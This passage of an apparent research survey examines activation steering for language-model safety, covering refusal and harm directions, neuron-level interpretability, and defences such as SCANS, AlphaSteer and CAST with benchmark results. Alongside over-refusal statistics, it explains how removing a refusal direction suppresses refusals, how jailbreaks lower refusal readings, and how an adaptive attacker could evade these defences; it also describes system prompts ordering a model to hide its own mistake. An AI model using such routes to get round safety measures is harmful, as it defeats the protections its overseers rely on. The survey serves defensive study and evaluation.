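In November 2026 Hewitt tested both parts of the hypothesis on common language models and ordinary steering goals. He trained steering vectors by gradient descent, with a penalty that discourages unrelated changes to the model's output. One of his four tasks is negative sentiment. Asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the steered model should write something that a judge model rates as negative. (He had used positive sentiment before, but ordinary answers already lean that way.)

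The first experiment tests "Intensity as Scaling", the idea that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. Hewitt trained one vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model toward only the first task, α₂v toward only the second, and so on. If v represented a single concept, a larger strength should have produced more of that concept, at least until the text became incoherent.

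A few neurons are enough to produce such behavior. Suppose x is the reading along v, and a later layer computes

first task = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

This equals 1 when x is 1, and 0 when x is 2 or more. If the layer computes the second task the same way, but with x − 2 in place of x, the result is 0 when x is 1 and 1 when x is 3. A push of 1 then triggers only the first task, and a push of 3 triggers only the second.

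The second experiment concerns "Composition as Addition". Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer toward their own task. Their sum steers toward a third task that has nothing to do with either, whereas the hypothesis predicts a mixture of the first two. Again a toy version is easy to build. With readings x along v₁ and y along v₂, let

first task = max(0, x − y)
second task = max(0, y − x)
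third task = max(0, x + y − 1)

Adding v₁ alone gives x = 1 and y = 0, which triggers only the first task. Adding v₂ alone triggers only the second. Adding both gives x = 1 and y = 1, so the first two tasks cancel and only the third remains. MLPs consist of similar operations, so a transformer's design does not rule out this behavior.

### Are trained vectors a fair test?

A steering vector has thousands of entries, and Hewitt's training imposed only a handful of constraints on them. Gradient descent may therefore have found activations that ordinary text never produces. The model's behavior on those activations may reveal little about how it represents negative sentiment when it reads a complaint.

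Hewitt expects this objection. As in the debate over averaging, he replies that trained vectors steer better and that critics should define what makes a vector natural. He grants that there may well be a definition that excludes his counterexamples.

The point about effectiveness doesn't really answer the objection, because a vector could steer well through pathways in the model that ordinary text seldom activates. It also seems possible for a critic to outline a definition, for example by requiring that ordinary text move activations along the vector by similar amounts. It is unclear whether Hewitt's vectors would fail that test.

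Hewitt cites a natural counterexample from 2024 work by Csordás and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks on a repetition task and found that they learned onion-like, nonlinear representations of position. These networks may not resemble large language models, though, and the counterexamples in large language models are artificial.

Hewitt's constructions don't refute even the strong form, which says that every concept has a direction. That claim allows other directions to steer without being any concept's direction, and v may be one of these. The constructions do refute a common inference, from "this vector steers toward flattery" to "this is the flattery direction, so more of it means more flattery". Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. He considers linearity an interesting approximation that holds sometimes and in some contexts, but too weak a regularity to base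 safety work on.

This means that testing a vector at one strength gives an operator poor evidence about its effects at another, and that two vectors tested separately also need to be tested together. Hewitt cites two papers, by van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), that found it difficult to steer several concepts at once reliably, although both also offer ways to make this more reliable.

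### Concepts that take up more than one dimension

Some concepts seem to need a plane or a wider region to represent them. The standard example is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues (2025) found arranged in a ring inside language models.

If the days of the week lie on a ring, no fixed steering vector can move every day one day forward, because that step is a rotation. With Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4 degrees further around a circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is still closest to Thursday and has moved toward Wednesday instead of Friday.

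A linear probe can still identify a weekday when the weekdays are arranged in a ring. The reading along Thursday's direction is 1 for Thursday and 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday. Hewitt therefore treats the weekdays as a mild case, in which a cyclic concept has a cyclic representation that remains linearly readable. Olah similarly argues in a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread that most interpretability work could adapt to concepts with several dimensions, but that researchers would have to start over if concepts did not add and scale.

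Refusal may also take up more than one dimension. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction whose removal suppresses refusal of harmful requests and whose addition makes models refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a later challenge from Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole cones of such directions. A cone of this kind contains every sum

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

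in which the b's are a few basis directions and no weight a is negative. With basis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), it covers a quarter of the plane, so two of its members can be as much as 90 degrees apart. Any member can control refusal.

A difference in means therefore finds one refusal direction among infinitely many, and a low value along that direction is weak evidence that the model won't refuse. This fits what Venkatesh and Kurapath proved about steering vectors in general. But Wollschläger and colleagues also used gradient-based methods, so the worry about naturalness applies to the cones too. Two perpendicular directions can affect the same computation in later layers, and *Minionese* notes that researchers must account for such nonlinear effects before calling two mechanisms distinct.

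### Recognizing harm and refusing

The usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes two concepts, harmfulness and refusal, because the model usually refuses harmful prompts. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated them by taking the difference in means at two different tokens. The difference at the last token of the user's instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at a token after the instruction, just before the answer, gives a refusal direction.

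Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The team then extracted both directions again from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. At layer 27, each still pointed roughly the same way as the corresponding direction from the prompts.

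That last result matters because noise can make one direction look like two. If two estimates of the same direction each contain independent noise three times as long as the direction, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. But noise that large would also have destroyed the match between prompts and answers. The team found the same structure in all five model families it tested.

Other studies from 2026 agree in part:

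- *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, although the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were five standard deviations apart. In only two of its four models did refusal seem to depend on harm specifically, and for GPT-OSS the evidence is a correlation. A third model responded to broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear.
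- *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured how a multilingual model's activations change when it refuses. At every layer this change was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It was also much larger in late layers, growing from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass had an effect that faded before the output.
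- *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) dropped its claim that refusal responds to something other than harm, because over-refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words had produced much of the low cosine behind it.

That flaw probably doesn't explain the *HARC* result, since the harmless prompts there were ordinary chat requests that a model rarely refuses. But such requests also differ from harmful instructions in topic and style, so the "harm" direction may partly reflect those differences.

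The separation helps explain why models fail to refuse harmful requests. Chua and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks lower the refusal reading but leave the harm reading high, while others lower the harm reading. In both cases the harm reading partly or fully returns while the model writes the harmful answer, which is a reason to monitor answers as well as prompts. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) similarly argues that in languages with little training data, models can recognize a harmful request and still fail to refuse it.

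The evidence also supports using separate directions to detect harm and to cause refusal, as conditional activation steering does. Strengthening only the harm direction may make a model represent a request as more harmful but still answer it.

### What single neurons add

Researchers first argued for learned dictionaries because many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, fire on several unrelated topics. This is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions spread over many neurons. SAEs try to recover those directions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two concepts, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both concepts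 even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. They read the neurons' outputs with Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which translates an intermediate activation into concepts by averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes in the activation affect what comes later.

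Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in response to both. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

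The 1% figure counts single occasions, so it doesn't rule out a neuron that serves one concept in one text and a different concept in another. Work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggests that this is uncommon too. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main role in Qwen3-32B, though the number depends on the chosen thresholds. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one role or one dominant role, but some are polysemantic.

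These findings weaken the original reason for learning a dictionary. If each neuron adds a fixed vector with a readable meaning, the model already contains a dictionary and computes the weights itself, so sparse coding isn't needed to estimate them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs are. Shone and Dunlap also use neuron vectors for steering. Because the model adds these vectors in its normal operation, they might even satisfy a critic of Hewitt's trained vectors.

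But a short list of neurons may not describe a large model. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model while raising its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons per token than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

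Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and they and the attention heads all write into a residual stream whose activations have 4,096 entries. The vectors they write must overlap, however clean each neuron is. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects such compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Most steering methods edit the residual stream, so they still have to deal with the overlap that concept dictionaries try to resolve. Switching off one neuron also wouldn't usually remove a piece of dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though those neurons were mostly readable.

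### From geometry to safety

Geometry is most useful for diagnosis. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request disguised in a code. If it failed to recognize the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it recognized the harm but did not use that knowledge, the link from recognition to refusal needs repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates do not distinguish these cases. Readings of harm and refusal inside the model could, but the paper withdrew its own attempt because its only evidence that its probe measured the right thing was a correlation.

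Geometry is much less useful for predicting how often a steered model will do harm. A cosine between two directions describes average activations at one layer, on prompts that a researcher chose. Attackers use other prompts, and later layers may respond to an edit in the nonlinear ways that Hewitt demonstrated, so a cosine of 0.1 between harm and refusal can't be converted into an attack success rate. A vector that no one would consider a natural concept could still make a model safer within the range of strengths that researchers have tested. Hewitt advises researchers to expect complex responses to any intervention, to rely on strong evaluations, and to use whatever controls and monitors models best.

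## Experiments on harmful requests

Researchers who test steering as a defence send the model both harmful and harmless requests so they can measure both attack success and over-refusal. PaCE made Llama 2 safer by removing harmful concepts, but most steering defences use a direction for refusal.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, at every layer and at each token between the instruction and the answer. They tested the resulting vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other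 behavior least.

Adding that one vector made the models refuse instructions they would normally follow. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Because refusal depends on one direction, anyone who has a model's weights can also use that direction to suppress refusals.

The model's refusal of the yoga request is odd because it described a harmless activity as hazardous. The vector was derived from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may represent harm as well as refusal.

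Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, on vague requests and on requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another most. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two small models, even five directions together do not fully capture refusal outside safety contexts. For a defence, the choice of which prompts to steer seems to matter more than the choice of refusal direction.

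### Why harmless requests get refused too

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal reading exceeds 5. A jailbreak has a reading of 3, a question about baking has 0, and "How do I kill the lights in my room?" has 4 because of the word "kill". Adding 2.5 to every reading gives 5.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The model now refuses the jailbreak, but it also refuses the harmless question about the lights.

Changing the steering strength can't fix this. A fixed vector raises every reading by the same amount, so the question about the lights always crosses the threshold before the jailbreak does.

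*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how the trade-off changes with steering strength. As strength increased, Qwen3-4B refused more unsafe requests, peaking at 90% to 95% depending on the dataset, but its refusal rate then fell almost to zero as stronger steering disrupted the model. It also refused up to about 52% of the safe requests in XSTest, which contains 250 safe questions that use alarming words and 200 unsafe ones. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B was harder to steer, and its refusal rate for unsafe requests peaked at 40% to 77%.

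A defence therefore needs a push that depends on the prompt, such as the gated one in conditional activation steering (CAST).

### SCANS: pushing harmless prompts away from refusal

Safety-conscious activation steering (SCANS) is applied to models that already refuse too much. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025) extract a refusal vector at each layer by taking the difference between the mean last-token activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. To choose which layers to steer, they check which words each vector makes more likely. In Llama 2 7B, vectors from layers 10 to 20 make words such as "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot" more likely, while those from earlier and later layers promote unrelated fragments. SCANS therefore steers only the middle layers.

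It also needs to estimate whether a prompt is harmful. Reading the last token of the prompt isn't enough, because a model that is about to refuse a safe question may represent it much like an unsafe one. Cao and colleagues append a positive reply such as "Sure" and measure how the activation changes between the end of the prompt and the end of the reply. They compare this change with the average change for known harmful prompts, using cosine similarity. If the similarity falls below a threshold, SCANS treats the prompt as harmless. The edit is

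h′ = h + σαv

where σ is +1 for a prompt that SCANS classifies as harmful and −1 for one it classifies as harmless. A harmless prompt thus gets a push away from refusal.

The table gives refusal rates before and after steering. OKTest consists of 300 safe questions that contain harmful words.

| Model | Safe XSTest questions | OKTest (all safe) | Unsafe XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 100% → 93.5% |
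| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 99.5% → 97.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 88.0% → 87.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 98.0% → 93.5% |

On average, false refusals fell by 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. But the share of unsafe XSTest questions that the models answered, shown in the last column, roughly doubled from 3.6% to 7.1%. A harmful prompt that the check misses is more dangerous under SCANS than under CAST, because SCANS then steers the model toward answering it.

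On two other sets of harmful requests, the steered models refused at least 97%. On one of these sets, steering raised Vicuna 7B's refusal rate from 76% to 98%. But the requests contained no jailbreaks, and the unsteered models already refused most of them, so the results don't give an attack success rate.

Cao and colleagues report little damage to the models' abilities. Perplexity rose by no more than one point on the 13-billion-parameter models, and the quality of summaries changed by about 1%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much more damage in *LLM-VA*, an independent test of SCANS on 12 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Across six tests of language skills and arithmetic, the average degradation was about 41%, which they attribute to overly large changes to the activations. SCANS also has no neutral setting, so it shifts the activations in one direction or the other even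 for a grammar question. The two studies used different tests and mostly different models, so both results could be right, but the second is a reason to doubt that SCANS transfers easily to other models.

### AlphaSteer: an edit that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer, which Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced, has no explicit gate. It multiplies the activation by a matrix Δ to get the steering vector:

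h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. Δh should be zero for harmless prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

One matrix can do both. In the earlier example, the baking question has the activation (1, 4) and the weapon request has (5, 4). The direction (4, −1) is perpendicular to the baking question's activation, because 4 × 1 − 1 × 4 = 0. The weapon request gives 4 × 5 − 1 × 4 = 16. So the rule

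steering vector = r × (4h₁ − h₂) / 16

adds nothing to the baking question and exactly r to the weapon request.

The directions perpendicular to every harmless activation form what is called the null space. To find it for many prompts at once, Sheng and colleagues put the harmless activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H and compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. If u is one of these eigenvectors, with length 1, its eigenvalue is

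uᵀHHᵀu = |Hᵀu|²

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared readings of all the harmless activations along u. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so an eigenvalue of zero means that none of the harmless prompts has any component along u. Collecting all such eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U gives the projection

P = UUᵀ

which keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space. For the harmless activations nothing remains, so PH = 0.

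AlphaSteer then builds its matrix as Δ = WP. This guarantees that ΔH = WPH = 0 for any W, which leaves W free to produce refusals. Sheng and colleagues choose the W that minimizes

|WPHₘ − R| + α|WP|

where the columns of Hₘ are the activations of harmful prompts and every column of R is the refusal vector r. The first term rewards sending each harmful activation to r, and the second keeps the matrix small to limit overfitting. A formula gives the best W directly, without gradient descent.

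With enough varied prompts, few eigenvalues are exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues treat a fixed percentage of the smallest ones as zero, so in practice harmless prompts are still steered slightly.

The guarantee also covers only harmless prompts that resemble the sample. In the toy example, a harmless question about sharpening kitchen knives might have the activation (3, 4) and would get (12 − 4)/16, or half, of the refusal vector. Conversely, a harmful prompt at (2, 8) would get none of it, because its activation is twice that of the baking question.

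### How AlphaSteer performed

Sheng and colleagues tested three models on 100 harmful questions, each disguised with seven known jailbreak methods. One method encodes the question in a cipher, another appends an optimized string of text, and another presents it as a task such as improving a piece of Python code. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the average attack success rate, the share of safe XSTest questions that the model did not answer, and accuracy on GSM8K.

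| Model and steering | Attack success | Safe questions refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 52.0% | 7.6% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed refusal vector | 0.0% | 96.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 19.4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 8.8% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 79.4% | 2.8% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed refusal vector | 0.0% | 28.4% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST | 32.7% | 6.4% | 0% |
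| Qwen 2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 4.4% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 75.3% | 18.0% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fixed refusal vector | 0.6% | 94.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CAST | 27.0% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 1.8% | 20.8% | 79% |

The fixed vector stopped almost every attack but made the models nearly useless. AlphaSteer stopped most attacks and raised over-refusal by less than three points. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it reduced the success rate of cipher attacks from 100% to 37%.

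CAST's score of zero on GSM8K is suspicious. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. If it did so for every problem on three different models, its threshold was probably badly chosen. In a later test by another team, CAST lowered the same Llama model's MMLU score by only 0.07 points.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts similar to known harmful requests. It started with 50 prompts per model, each of which had already drawn a usable harmful answer from that model. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbors. Five of the neighbors kept the original prompt's structure, and five reused its harmful words in an innocent context.

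Each cell in the next table shows the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of harmless neighbors refused. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to a reading of harm.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1%, 1.4% | 32.2%, 0.8% | 31.2%, 2.9% | 18.2%, 1.2% |
| Fixed refusal vector | 95.6%, 33.2% | 89.9%, 36.8% | 88.4%, 52.2% | 87.1%, 71.6% |
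| CAST | 82.5%, 17.6% | 67.5%, 8.6% | 81.5%, 29.2% | 58.5%, 23.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9%, 15.6% | 77.2%, 4.0% | 88.5%, 34.7% | 87.6%, 13.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5%, 5.8% | 73.2%, 4.2% | 87.7%, 26.2% | 65.8%, 5.2% |

AlphaSteer still has one of the better balances, but it looks less impressive than in its own paper. On Llama 3.1 8B, it refused 26.2% of the harmless neighbors, compared with 8.8% of the safe XSTest questions in the original test. Most of the extra refusals were for prompts with the structure of a harmful request, and few were for prompts with its words. The null-space argument predicts such errors if the original sample of harmless prompts contained few with that structure.

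AlphaSteer also lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points on Llama, 4.9 on Qwen, and more than 10 on Mistral and Gemma, although MMLU questions are harmless and should trigger almost no steering. On Llama, CAST left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged but refused 29.2% of the harmless neighbors, so a test of general knowledge can fail to detect unwarranted refusals.

Other comparisons are mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' 12-model test, AlphaSteer was the strongest of the existing methods and kept 94.5% of the models' performance on the six skills tests. But Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that AlphaSteer did worse than DSAS at reducing toxic text, with the widest gap on Qwen 2.5 7B. Sheng and colleagues had used AlphaSteer to cut attack success to 2.7% on a model of the same size and family. Toxic text and jailbreaks are different problems, and each team had reason to tune its own method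 most carefully.

### Steering throughout the answer

Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so if an attack gets the model past its usual opening refusal, little may stop it from continuing. The defence in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) therefore checks and corrects every token the model writes. The paper tests it on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B.

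Their attacks were malicious system prompts, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. In one scenario, the system prompt tells the model that it missed a security flaw in a code review and orders it to deflect questions about the mistake, and the user then asks about the review. Other prompts tell the model to be dismissive toward people in distress.

To find a direction for honesty, Herbster and colleagues recorded the model's own honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios and trained a probe to separate them. The probe also supplies a boundary m between the two groups. If a token has a reading ρ below m, one version of the method reflects it across the boundary:

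h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1 and a boundary of 2, a reading of −1 becomes 5, and a reading of 1.5 becomes 2.5. A reading of 3 is on the honest side and stays the same. A second version sets every token's reading that is below the boundary to one target value, such as 4. Both versions resemble the floor in activation capping, but they move the reading past the boundary instead of just up to it.

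A judge model scored the steered Llama's honesty at about 62 to 77 out of 100 across the methods, and its coherence at about 87 to 89. The same honesty direction raised Llama's score on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, from 53.6% to 75.5% with reflection and to 81.2% with the fixed target. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered the score to 46.2%, and the direction from the original model then raised it to 74.6% and 79.4%, respectively.

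Adding a fixed vector to every token lowered scores on all three capability tests, which included MMLU. Reflection preserved scores best. The fixed target lowered scores when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward honesty, because ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary and was pushed unnecessarily. Reflection moves such tokens only slightly because its push shrinks near the boundary.

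The study by Herbster and colleagues supports steering throughout an answer, but it is only indirect evidence that this would defend against harmful requests. They did not measure attack success on such requests or over-refusal, and they leave refusal to future work. Refusal also differs from honesty because it usually happens once, at the start of an answer. Applying the method to harmful requests would require a direction that detects harmful content partway through an answer and an edit that makes the model stop there.

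### Judges, models and attackers

Most of these numbers come from automated judges, some of which are poor. Cao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, although they also had people check some answers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared this kind of search with an independent judge on 160 steered answers. When the search flagged a refusal, it was right 97.9% of the time, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals. It missed polite refusals that lacked a phrase such as "I cannot". At the highest steering strength, the two methods agreed only half the time, because the model produced repetitive nonsense that the search counted as not refusing.

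Arditi and colleagues paired their phrase search with a separate model that checked for harmful content, which avoids part of the problem. The trained classifier in PatchBench did better, agreeing with the majority of three human raters on 92.6% of 202 answers. But it missed 11 of the 78 refusals the raters found, so the true over-refusal rates are probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

Judges also need a definition of harm, and benchmarks define it differently, so a refusal that counts as an error on one test may be correct on another. Zhang and colleagues tried each method on five datasets not used for training, and every method's performance varied between them. They cite earlier work which found that nearly half the prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, could count as harmful under different criteria.

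Another weakness is that most tests of refusal steering used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first. Sheng and colleagues say it is unknown how well AlphaSteer works on larger models and on large reasoning models. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a measurement of its activations at the end of the prompt comes long before it complies or refuses.

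The most serious gap is the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. The main tests of SCANS included no jailbreaks, and the seven attacks used on AlphaSteer are all older than the method. Even someone who can only send text to a steered model can reword a request until the defence fails. Against AlphaSteer, the attacker would look for wording that keeps the activation out of the null space, because the method has no effect outside it. Against SCANS, fooling the check would also make the steering help the attacker. The attack success rates in these studies are therefore best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve.

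## Comparisons with prompting and training

Operators can also try to make a model safer with a better prompt or fine-tuning, and most companies already do both. Tests of refusal steering mainly compare steering methods with one another, so they don't show whether steering is a better choice than either. A few studies compare steering with these alternatives on the same task.

### AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests both concept detection and steering. The steering test measures how well a method can bring a chosen concept into a model's answers. It uses the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and takes its concepts from automated descriptions of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public catalog of such features. The model gets an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and should follow it while also including the concept, such as baseball. In the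 prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include baseball, and this prompt comes before the instruction.

GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. An ordinary average would give 1.33 to a good poem that never mentions baseball, so a method could score well by leaving the model unchanged. The harmonic mean gives that poem zero, and it also gives zero when a method steers so hard that the model just repeats "baseball". A steering vector therefore needs a strength at which the concept appears and the text still makes sense, and some vectors may have no such strength.

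AxBench found that prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than even simple baselines. The benchmark took its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so the SAE dictionary had a feature for every concept. This might seem to favor SAEs, but if a label is wrong, the test steers with the wrong feature.

### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

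In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced Neuronpedia's feature labels with tags from Stack Exchange posts and kept the 50 best-matched pairs of features and tags from each of 11 forums. They then ran AxBench's test on the larger Gemma model. For each feature, they generated answers to 20 instructions at each of 20 steering strengths, used some of the instructions to choose the best strength, and scored that strength on the rest.

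On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

The features still scored below prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because the model understands a tag such as "baseball" more easily than many automated descriptions. The gap in concept score mostly closed, meaning that steering brought in the topic nearly as reliably as prompting did. The remaining gap must therefore come from steering doing more damage to fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful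 in production.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE features were tested on simpler concepts, which had also helped prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the best matches on each forum, whereas an operator usually starts with a concept, and the dictionary may not have a good feature for it. Training LoRA on the same tags would have been a fairer test.

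Better strengths probably explain little of Jørgensen and Hansen's gain over AxBench. They present choosing a separate strength for each feature as an improvement, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a strength for each concept. And when Jørgensen and Hansen ran the new test on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to AxBench's. Better labels explain part of the gain, and so does the choice of features, because the selected features beat random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels.

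SAEs with about 10 active features per token, the sparsest available, steered about as well as less sparse ones. Steering also worked almost as well when features were chosen only by which posts activate them, without requiring that they visibly affect the model's output. This is somewhat surprising, since a direction that detects a concept well may fail to control it.

### Steering with single neurons

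Steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires training one for each model, and often for each layer. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, skip this step and steer with the model's own neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. If a neuron's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and its activity is 0.5, the model adds (0.3, 0.4). A researcher who steers with the same vector at strength 3 adds (1.8, 2.4), whatever the neuron's activity. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the model adds its vector only in contexts that activate the neuron.

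The hard part is finding the right neuron among hundreds of thousands. Vectors chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Working without labels therefore seems to hurt detection more than steering.

Neurons and relabeled SAE features both steer better than AxBench's results for SAEs would suggest, and in both cases the researchers focused on selecting which neurons or features to use. Neither result changes prompting's place at the top of AxBench's ranking. Prompting beats trained steering methods there, so if neurons only match those methods, prompting may well beat neurons too.

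### Whether prompting is a fair baseline

Jørgensen and Hansen say the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers trained the model specifically to follow instructions. That training helps prompts but not steering vectors. The difference matters when testing whether a direction represents baseball, because a direction can represent the concept well and still be a worse way than prompting to get a poem about it. It matters much less to an operator, who benefits from the training regardless and has no reason to choose a worse tool because it lacked that advantage.

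AxBench's task also favors prompting because no user objects to a topic like baseball, and this bias should concern an operator more. In a jailbreak, the user writes text meant to defeat the operator's instructions, and the model receives both as input text. When Luo and colleagues tested DACO on a Qwen model, prompting protected against jailbreaks less than even vector addition did, and it caused the most over-refusal. These results show that AxBench's ranking need not carry over to safety, but they don't prove that steering resists attackers better, because the team has its own steering method to promote and a safety prompt is easy to write badly.

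AxBench's steering test also measures only how well a method adds a concept. Safety researchers more often try to suppress a concept or make the model refuse, and how well a method adds concepts may not predict how well it does either of these.

### Steering and DPO on the same data

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) ran the most direct comparison of steering with safety training. They gave each method the same 5,406 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety data set. Each example is a prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer. They tested the methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

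Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer the safe answer. Let s be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the safe answer, and u the factor for the unsafe one. DPO minimizes

−log σ(β(log s − log u))

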